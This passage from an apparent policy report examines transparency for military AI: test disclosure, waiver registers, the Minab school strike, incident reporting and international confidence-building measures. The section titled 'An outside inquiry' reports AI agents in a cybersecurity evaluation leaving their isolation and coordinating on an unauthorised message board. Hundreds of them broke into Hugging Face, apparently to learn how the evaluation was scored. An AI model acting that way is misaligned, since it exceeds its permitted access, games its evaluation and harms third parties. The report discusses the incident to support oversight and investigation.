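Failure modes are the most dangerous item to disclose. A commander has to know that the spotter misses carriers under wet camouflage nets, but if the enemy finds out, it will use nets to hide its carriers. The public needs to know only that testers found a serious weakness in March and that nobody had corrected it by September.

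Legislators in closed session see more than the public but can't tell voters what they saw, so voters can't hold them responsible for doing nothing about a bad test result. The public therefore needs to be given some facts directly, and dates and counts are usually safe enough to release.

### Published rules and test results

The Pentagon already publishes much of its guidance on testing AI, so outsiders know that its 2024 manual left out generative AI and can ask how the department tests the models on GenAI.mil. An enemy who read the manual would not learn which systems the department had tested or how they performed.

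The department has been less open about targeting. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine on how American forces choose targets but did not publish it, although the document isn't classified. NDTV reports that earlier editions have appeared online, sometimes after Freedom of Information Act requests, but that the public can now get only the 2018 version. The department had also revised the doctrine in September 2024, so the public version is at least two revisions out of date.

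They know about the new text from Bloomberg's reporting. A chapter on the future suggests that fast-moving wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also tells forces not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight, and it adds material on limiting civilian harm. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The Joint Staff described the revisions as significant. The department has not published them, so it has withheld the reassuring passages along with the alarming ones.

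One reason to withhold targeting doctrine is that an enemy who knows each step can see where to interfere. But the department accepted that risk when it published earlier editions. It could also publish the new chapter separately, because a general discussion of future autonomy reveals little about upcoming targets.

In November, the Pentagon's AI office also removed most of its leaders from its website. The office, formerly CDAO, became the Super Intelligence Office this autumn after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the site now lists only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who directs the Maven Smart System. An unnamed source told Vincent that the officer whose appointment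 to the job DefenseScoop covered in August no longer holds it, and that several other senior posts are empty.

Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". Reorganisations are common, and the names may return. Officers who work on targeting might also have reason to fear for their safety. But a list of posts that marks which are vacant would endanger nobody and show whether anyone is in charge of Maven.

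The department has not disclosed results either. The seven pace-setting projects had to give their first demonstrations by July. War on the Rocks reports that the department missed this deadline and did not say where the projects stood. Without that information, even people who accept speed as the measure of success, as Hegseth does, cannot tell whether his policy is working.

DOT&E's annual report has long been the best public source on how weapons perform in tests. Since its fiscal year 2021 report, the office has also prepared a restricted edition containing unclassified information that the government keeps from the public. It lets Congress and programme staff see details that an enemy could exploit. But officials can also restrict a result because it is embarrassing, and readers of the public edition cannot tell whether information was withheld for that reason or for security.

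For each system, the public edition should state whether the test was adequate and whether the system was effective and suitable for combat, and the restricted edition should explain why. DOT&E should mark where it has left something out. It also has to keep its reports online, which it failed to do this year.

### A register of waivers

Outsiders who know the rules also need to know how often officials waive them. Congress took a step towards this in the defence authorisation act for 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to the defence committees, describing the weapon and giving the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, adds that the section gives Congress a view of the department's legal analysis.

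These are the right details, but the section covers only one directive. The vehicle spotter doesn't come under that directive's review, so the Barrier Removal Board could waive the spotter's trials without triggering a report under section 1061. Congress could close the gap by requiring a register of every waiver of a test requirement for military AI. A sample entry might look like this:

| Item | Full entry, for auditors and the defence committees | Public entry |
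|---|---|---|
| Number | 14 | 14 |
| System | Vehicle spotter, version 3.2 | Decision-support system |
| Missing evidence | 2,700 of 3,000 trials, and all trials in snow | Operational testing incomplete |
| Reason | The old version misses the enemy's new carriers | Urgent military need |
| Conditions | One named unit, daylight only, second analyst | One unit, extra human checks |
| Tester's opinion | Opposed, because 1 target in 100 could be wrong | Opposed |
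| Signed by | The Deputy Secretary | The Deputy Secretary |
| Expires | 30 June | 30 June |

The public entry is vague but useful. Entries are numbered consecutively, so readers who see 13 and 15 know that 14 has been withheld. On 1 July they can ask whether the waiver ended. If officials renewed it, as they had 20 of the other 25, granting exceptions has become the policy. If the army has only one decision-support system, the public entry identifies it, so officials should use a broader category.

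The number of waivers also means little without the number of systems. Five waivers suggest that officials rarely make exceptions if the army has 500 systems, but that they hardly test if it has six. The army therefore needs an inventory that lists each AI system, its version, its task, its users and the date of its last test. The public could see totals for each type of use. The 2026 act moves the intelligence agencies in this direction. According to Lawfare, section 6602 requires each agency to track the safety, efficacy and lawfulness of its AI systems, and section 6603 calls for testing standards based on risk.

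Auditors have to check that these lists are complete, using a source that the programme did not prepare, such as the spotter's computer logs. Suppose a unit leaves one in ten serious errors out of its records. An auditor who finds 30 serious errors in the logs and looks for each in the unit's records has a 96% chance of discovering at least one omission (1 − 0.9^30). The auditor could not discover any omissions from the unit's records alone.

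The Pentagon's inspector general and GAO can both examine secret programmes. The Secretary of Defense can stop an inspector general's investigation on certain national security grounds, but Congress must then be notified and receive the Secretary's reasons. This is a good model for secrecy in general because officials can't withhold something without someone else knowing that they have done so.

### Reports to Congress

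Under Section 1061, Congress is told about exceptions, but Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wants it to be told about ordinary deployments too. Her bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers AI for "high-consequence" uses, including target recommendation and intelligence fusion, so it would apply to Maven and the vehicle spotter.

The Secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first operational use. The notice would describe the mission, summarise the tests, set out the main safeguards and limits, and identify the people responsible for decisions. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could send it up to 48 hours after deployment and explain the delay.

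The duty is weak mainly because it applies only to the first deployment of a *category* of application. Once the Pentagon had notified Congress about targeting software, it could arguably field a second targeting tool, or a completely retrained version of the first, without another notice. The bill would work better if it required a new notice whenever old test results no longer applied.

Congress has not passed Gillibrand's bill, and most of the other proposals depend on the defence authorisation act for 2027. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The House subcommittee responsible for AI wants the Pentagon's updated policy to make decision-support systems auditable as well. Both measures would give investigators records to inspect after a bad strike.

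Requiring reports does not ensure that the Pentagon sends them. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) notes that the Senate's version of the bill combines many reporting requirements with limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The penalty is small, but it falls on the people responsible for the reports and does not take equipment from troops.

In November, President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A government can reasonably want to protect secrets in a contractor's files, but if a request concerns a failed test, the directive gives early warning to officials who may have ignored that test.

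The 2027 act's prospects were unclear in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* shows negotiators were still working on it afterwards. Democrats, who will control both chambers in the next Congress, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, so its officials will probably receive more requests even if these provisions fail.

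### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

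Several important facts about the Minab school strike can be established without the Pentagon. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess.

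In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's 18-page report isn't binding. The White House dismissed the report.

The public knows how the school became a target only from unnamed officials, some of whom took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told Bloomberg that the military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left planners little time to check each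 one.

Planners entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.

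Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the site. These reviews were routine but not required, and nobody can say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Palantir may be right, since Maven may have accurately displayed what the database contained. The officials' criticism can also be right, because people who believe that a machine is checking the records may stop checking them, and the system of people and software can then fail even though the software meets its specification.

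One could also argue that AI had little to do with the strike on the school, since people have made similar mistakes without modern AI. In May 1999, American bombers destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA misidentified the building and military databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. More automation might have saved the school. According to NDTV, several targeting experts think software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps. After the strike, Palantir added a function that searches the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some.

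Three facts would settle much of the dispute: what Maven showed about the record's age, whether its AI or a person moved the school up the list, and whether anyone had tested Maven with outdated records. A tester could have planted 20 outdated records among 1,000 and counted how many reached the final list. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether anyone ran such a test.

As far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had released no findings on the Iran school strike by early December, nine months after the strike. Press reports say that a preliminary review had concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By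 September, officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

Earlier governments gave explanations faster. The director of the CIA publicly explained the Belgrade bombing to Congress after 11 weeks. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon admitted the mistake within three weeks and presented findings in about nine. Both cases involved fewer deaths and simpler events, but the Pentagon could at least have said whose missiles hit the school.

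The House's draft of the 2027 act would require the Pentagon to send the House committee the Minab report within 30 days of completing it. This gives officials a reason never to complete it. In October, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. The deadline would be much harder to avoid if it ran from the date of the strike, with an interim report due if the investigation was unfinished.

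### Reporting incidents

An inquiry into a disaster comes too late for the victims, so an army also needs to collect smaller failures. A House subcommittee set out a detailed plan for this in May, in section 1501 of its part of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Staff would have to report an event promptly if an AI system

- caused unintended operational, safety or security harm;
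- operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- seriously degraded a mission or became unreliable in realistic conditions;
- behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last item covers near misses, which are often more informative than accidents because there are more of them. Take the earlier case in which analysts pass on one wrong target in 1,000 proposals and catch nine wrong marks for each one they miss. If the army recorded only the wrong targets that analysts passed on, it would need about 3,000 proposals to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If it also recorded the wrong marks they caught, it would need about 300. A unit that makes 20 proposals a day would reach 300 in about two weeks, but would need five months to reach 3,000.

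A designated official would sort each report by whether it needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. If it needed a department-wide response, the department would have to write a plan and confirm that it had made any fixes before anyone continued using the system. This requirement might have mattered at Dhahran in 1991, because the Army already knew about the timing error in Patriot's software.

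But the definition covers only events in which "an artificial intelligence system causes" harm or misbehaves, and Palantir could say that Maven did neither at Minab. A broader definition would include harm that an AI system's output, or people's reliance on it, contributed to. Gillibrand's bill lists different incidents, mostly involving stolen models, tampering and dangerous model behaviour, and Minab would probably count only if the Secretary decided to include it.

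People will not report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. American aviation dealt with this by having pilots send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The House plan borrows part of this approach by calling for non-punitive reporting and forbidding retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, including employees of subcontractors. But the reports would go to an official whom the Secretary appoints, and the protection applies only to punishment "on the basis of that report alone", so a manager who found a second reason could still punish the person who reported.

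Protection must also cover people who take their concerns outside the department. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. AI does not appear to have played a part, but the case shows how the Pentagon handles an inquiry into its own failures. The Army's report has nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The investigators concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent deaths, although some soldiers described shortcomings in sworn statements.

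CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded at the post in Kuwait where an Iranian drone killed six soldiers, sent a complaint to the armed services committees on 13 November. He alleges that commanders ignored warnings about the post's weak defences. WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* quotes his view that the military "investigating itself just isn't really working". His allegations may be wrong, but Congress can now compare the Army's account with his.

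The House plan would also give the defence committees an annual report from 2027 to 2031, with the number of incidents, the main trends and any recommended changes. The report would be unclassified but could include a classified annex. The totals could make units that report honestly look worse than those that don't. If one unit has 50 incidents and reports 40, and another has 100 and reports five, the first looks eight times worse despite having half as many incidents. The department should give the number of uses alongside the number of incidents, have auditors estimate how many incidents go unreported, and avoid ranking units by these figures.

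### An outside inquiry

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, published reports the same day.

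METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Findings this specific must rest on detailed records of the agents' activity, not just a summary from OpenAI's press office.

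This compares well with Minab. Six weeks after the attack ended, the public had outside findings to compare with the company's own account. The victim had also been free to speak first, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet for long. At Minab, Iran and the United Nations could describe the damage, but only the Pentagon has the records of how the target was chosen.

It is still an imperfect template. METR cannot compel a company to hand over records, so another company could refuse or provide only some of them. METR described the investigation as brief. Its view of the agents' motives may also be less reliable than its counts, because a model's written reasoning does not always show why the model acted.

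A military inquiry would need some different rules. The investigators would need security clearances and a legal right of access to the logs, the target records and the people involved. The department could remove secret facts from the published version, but it would have to mark each deletion and could not change the conclusions. If the department had not finished its security review within, say, 60 days, the investigators could at least publish whether the army had followed its own testing rules. For Minab, neither Central Command nor Palantir could choose the investigators.

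### What should stay secret

The most serious objection to public reporting is that enemies can read the reports too. If DOT&E published that wet nets hide carriers from the spotter, the enemy could put them on every carrier within weeks, and soldiers might die because of a report meant to improve safety. Facts that are harmless on their own can also reveal sensitive information when combined. A unit's name in one document and the date of a waiver in another could together show who is using untested software.

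Disclosing a fault becomes much less dangerous with time. Once engineers have corrected the fault with nets, the old result is mainly of historical interest, and with a new model every month this may not take long. However, a new version can inherit its predecessor's weaknesses, especially if the supplier trained both on similar images, so testers should check that the current version does not share an old fault before publishing it. A fixed date for reconsidering secrecy also keeps officials from postponing the decision indefinitely.

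When disclosure can't be delayed, the army can protect sensitive details by publishing only totals. If testers tried the spotter in 20 conditions, the army could announce that it passed in 17 and that commanders may not use it in the other three. The enemy would learn that the spotter fails in some conditions, which it probably assumed already, but not which ones. The army has to choose its totals honestly, because overall accuracy can look good even when most of the spotter's marks are wrong.

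Reviewers with security clearances can see information that would be unsafe to publish even after a delay or in aggregate. GAO already does such reviews, and when its findings contain sensitive details, it can give Congress a full report and publish a version without them. The public then has to trust the reviewer, which is reasonable only if the reviewer is independent and is allowed to say publicly that the army broke its rules. Reviewers also need enough staff, because a committee with three experts cannot follow hundreds of systems.

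Uncorrected weaknesses, hidden test images and the identities of units using a system in a current operation should stay secret. So should the existence of some highly sensitive programmes, which the public would see only as part of a total. In these cases, even a short delay before publication or a carefully worded summary may reveal too much, so reviewers with security clearance are the only outside check.

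The objection is much weaker for the names of an office's vacant posts, the number of waivers or an unclassified chapter on the future of targeting. It is also weaker when the enemy has already seen what happened. Iran knows which building the missiles hit, and people at the site recovered missile fragments. The Pentagon may have good reason to withhold details of how its databases connect, since an enemy could use an outdated record to hide a real base, but it could black out those pages and publish the rest.

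## What states disclose to one another

An army that hides the vehicle spotter's weaknesses from its own public has even stronger reasons to hide them from a rival. But a rival that knows nothing about how the army tests and controls its AI has to guess whether an incident was deliberate. If a software failure sends a drone across a border, officers on the other side may have only minutes to decide whether an attack has begun.

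Confidence-building measures are steps states take to prevent such misjudgements without limiting their forces. Governments share information with each other or agree on how their forces will behave when they meet. The table gives an invented example of each main kind for military AI.

| Measure | Example | What the other side can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring policy | A government announces that its automatic guns never fire on crewed aircraft without a person's approval. | Very little, unless a gun fires on one |
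| Exchanging test practice | Two armies swap their manuals for testing drones in snow. | Whether the manual is sensible, but not whether anyone follows it |
| Notifying exercises or deployments | A navy gives five days' notice that 50 uncrewed boats will exercise in a named area. | Whether the boats turn up where and when the navy promised |
| Marking autonomous systems | A boat shows a particular light while software is steering it. | Whether the light is on, but not what is steering |
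| Crisis channel | A duty officer calls to warn that a drone no longer responds to commands. | Whether the drone behaves as the officer described |

States can easily declare a policy, but their rivals can rarely check whether they follow it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side's planners learned something about the other's intentions, but neither president offered a way to confirm them.

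In war, an enemy may attack a marked boat more readily because it knows that nobody is aboard, so marking is best suited to peacetime patrols, when both sides want to avoid an accident. Some boats can also switch between remote control and autonomy, so the light would have to change when they do.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1967, the US destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for such encounters:

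- A ship that is watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship of the other side.
- Ships exercising with submerged submarines must show a signal to warn others.
- Each side must announce activities that endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas, normally three to five days in advance.
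- The two sides exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés and meet every year to discuss them.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not need inspections, because an American captain could see when Soviet guns were aimed at his ship. He could photograph the breach, and American officers could raise it at the next annual meeting. Each navy also had a reason to comply, since the other could harass its ships in return. The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet, so neither side had to trust the other with its security.

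American naval officers credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters, though relations between the two countries were improving in 1972 anyway. It did not stop every incident. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea.

Similar rules could work for uncrewed boats and aircraft. In 2021, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Paul Scharre of CNAS proposed an incidents agreement for autonomous systems. A boat could be programmed to keep a safe distance from others and avoid pointing weapons at them, and the other navy would notice if it didn't. But if 50 boats run the same faulty software, they may all break the rule, and there is no captain to reprimand. The navy that owns them would have to promise to correct the fault before sending them out again.

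Such an agreement would also reveal little about testing. A captain who sees a boat swerve cannot tell whether it went through 300 trials or 3,000. If a poorly tested boat behaved dangerously in one encounter in 1,000, and the two navies met 20 times a month, the other side would wait about four years, on average, to see the first failure. To learn about each other's testing before something goes wrong, states have to ask for other information.

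### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023) reprint the text with a commentary under the same title. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and 54 by the following March, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Britain, France, Germany and Japan were among them, but China was not. In November 2023, analysts told Wang of the South China Morning Post that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options.

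Under the Declaration, states should subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance within their well-defined uses" throughout its life. If a system keeps learning in service, they should also check that its safety features still work. Steene and Jenks explain that testing should be more rigorous where a failure would have worse consequences. That is sensible, but it comes without a numerical standard. One state could call 300 trials of the vehicle spotter rigorous, another could disagree, and nothing in the text would settle the matter.

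States also promise to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". They decide what is appropriate and have no deadline. The Declaration does call for development methods and data that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". According to Steene and Jenks, this does not call for audits by anyone outside a state's defence establishment. Steene helped develop the Declaration as a Pentagon policy adviser, so this is probably what the American drafters intended. Neither a rival state nor an auditor who works for the legislature has a claim to see the records.

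The endorsing states have set up a way to exchange information. In March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries met at the State Department and planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Such groups can spread good test methods among friendly armies, but they are less useful for preventing misjudgement between rivals because China does not take part.

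### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to bring governments, companies and researchers together. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports how many countries endorsed each summit's document. More than 50, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024, but China did not. By late February 2026, only 40 of the 85 states that attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, had endorsed its "Pathways to Action", and neither the United States nor China was among them.

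The list of states in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) has since grown to 45. It includes Britain, Ukraine and Pakistan, but not Russia, India or Israel.

All three documents are voluntary, and they became more specific over time. In Seoul, states committed to further discussions on measures such as "rigorous testing and evaluation (T&E) protocols", according to the text in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. They also encouraged "the exchange of information and consultations on good practices and lessons learned".

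The REAIM text from A Coruña (2026) is more practical. It invites states to make testing part of procurement and to tie each system to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". The Pentagon's guidance on task-based certification follows the same idea.

The disclosure provisions are weaker. States may share "appropriate information" about their policies and oversight, and about their methods for legal reviews and risk assessment, "where consistent with national security". The list does not mention test results. The text also calls for incident reporting, but as a national measure, so an army could comply by reporting accidents to its own ministry. It suggests visits to facilities and crisis communication, but does not include notice of deployments or the marking of autonomous systems.

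The text's greater detail may have reduced support for it. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. But the summit also coincided with a dispute between the United States and Europe over Greenland, and some governments may have withheld their endorsement for reasons that had little to do with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than in Seoul. RSIS found no sign that anyone had agreed to host a fourth summit.

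### Votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, which adopted their second resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations press service. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology and American troops under central control, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

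The objection is strong given how little the resolution asked for. It authorised a three-day meeting and asked UN staff to summarise it, but did not require any state to test its systems or disclose anything about them. The meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026, and Klare reports that the United States did not attend. A 2025 report on military AI by the UN secretary-general disclosed a little more. It included contributions from individual states, so governments could at least read one another's stated policies.

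Nuclear-armed states were even more guarded about their nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems, including any that contain AI. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and RSIS notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The year before, Biden and Xi had accepted a narrower commitment, that a person would make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This still allows AI in the warning systems that inform that person.

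### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that risk assessment should be part of the "design, development, testing and deployment cycle". They have not agreed on how much testing is enough or whether states should show the results to anyone else.

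A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) says the report contains "elements for an instrument", which campaigners wanted to turn into a binding treaty within a year. Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants complained early in the year that a draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Without such language, a treaty could require human control of a weapon but no evidence that the weapon does what its operators expect.

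The members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November until early on the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Under the convention, a single objection can block a decision. The members agreed to two more years of work to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

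The new mandate is somewhat better than another round of discussion. The experts may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But members disagreed over procedure, so the conference could not review how they were carrying out the existing convention. That is a bad sign for any plan to have states examine each other's weapon tests. The talks also cover only autonomous weapons, so the vehicle spotter and Maven would probably fall outside a treaty even if members agreed on one.

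### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi met in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance while insisting on a central role for the United Nations.

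Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, went further in November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so an official transcript would be better evidence. If the quotation is accurate, test methods are on the agenda of a dialogue that includes both leading AI powers, as neither REAIM nor the Political Declaration now does. But "before their release" suggests commercial models, and his reported remarks do not mention targeting software or weapons.

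The incident channel is still mostly an intention. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would share. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war.

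In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said he expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to another country's computers could count as an incident. He also said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

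The Hugging Face attack shows why Triolo's condition matters. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, the White House could have denied American involvement in good faith for a week. Armed forces would need the same internal reporting, and their secrecy rules would make it harder for a duty officer to tell a foreign government what had gone wrong.

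A crisis channel is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for technical staff might survive a crisis better than one for ministers, because a call about a malfunction carries less political meaning. Triolo thought the survival of such a channel would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

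### Duties to report

None of these instruments gives a state the right to check another state's tests. The table shows where the United States and China stand on each one, and what members have to tell each other.

| Instrument | United States | China | What states must tell each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse | "Appropriate" information, as a political promise |
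| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Nothing |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Nothing, though the text encourages sharing |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Voted against | Did not vote against | Nothing |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Nothing so far |
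| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Serious incidents, once the two sides define them |

The incident channel is the only one of these that might produce regular information about failures, and it has the fewest members. The larger forums can still be useful, because an official who wants money for a test range can point to the government's public promise. Allies can also ask why the government has not published anything, though no rule requires it to answer.

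### What Chinese and American experts agreed on

Experts in unofficial talks have agreed on more than their governments have. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts worked on for almost two years. They met in a "track 2" dialogue, in which academics and former officials talk without committing their governments.

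The group agreed on 22 practices. Armies should test systems in conditions as close as possible to real use, keep testing after deployment, and examine how people and software work together. They should identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command systems, and look for new hazards before using a system in a new setting. Until states have more experience, the experts want them to follow the precautionary principle, proceeding cautiously with any product whose effects are unknown or disputed.

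The experts recommend that states publish "aspects of their processes and approaches" to testing military AI, but do not ask them to publish results. An army could comply by publishing a manual that explains how it chooses test conditions, who carries out the tests and when it repeats them. The Pentagon's 2024 manual partly does this. The experts also want governments to share lessons from development and deployment, and to consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". Other practices do not settle whether any of this should become binding or how anyone would enforce it.

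Several things probably made agreement easier. The participants did not have to reveal secrets or defend their governments' past conduct. They set no failure rates, so nobody had to admit that a particular weapon would fall short. Most of the practices also help the army that follows them, whatever its rivals do.

The content is close to that of the Political Declaration, which China did not endorse. This suggests that China objected at least partly to joining an American initiative, or to making any official promise, and not to the idea of rigorous testing. This evidence is weak, though, because people who spend two years in such a dialogue are probably more open to cooperation than the officials who would have to sign.

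### Whether shared standards help a rival

If testing makes weapons work better, sharing test methods could help an enemy. Suppose a rival fires 1,000 missiles at vehicles that its AI system flagged as armoured carriers, but one in ten is a bus. The shared method helps the rival cut that error rate to one in 100, so the same number of missiles hits 90 fewer buses and 90 more carriers. If both belong to the country that shared the method, many fewer of its civilians die, but more of its soldiers do. A government that expected a war might well decide not to share.

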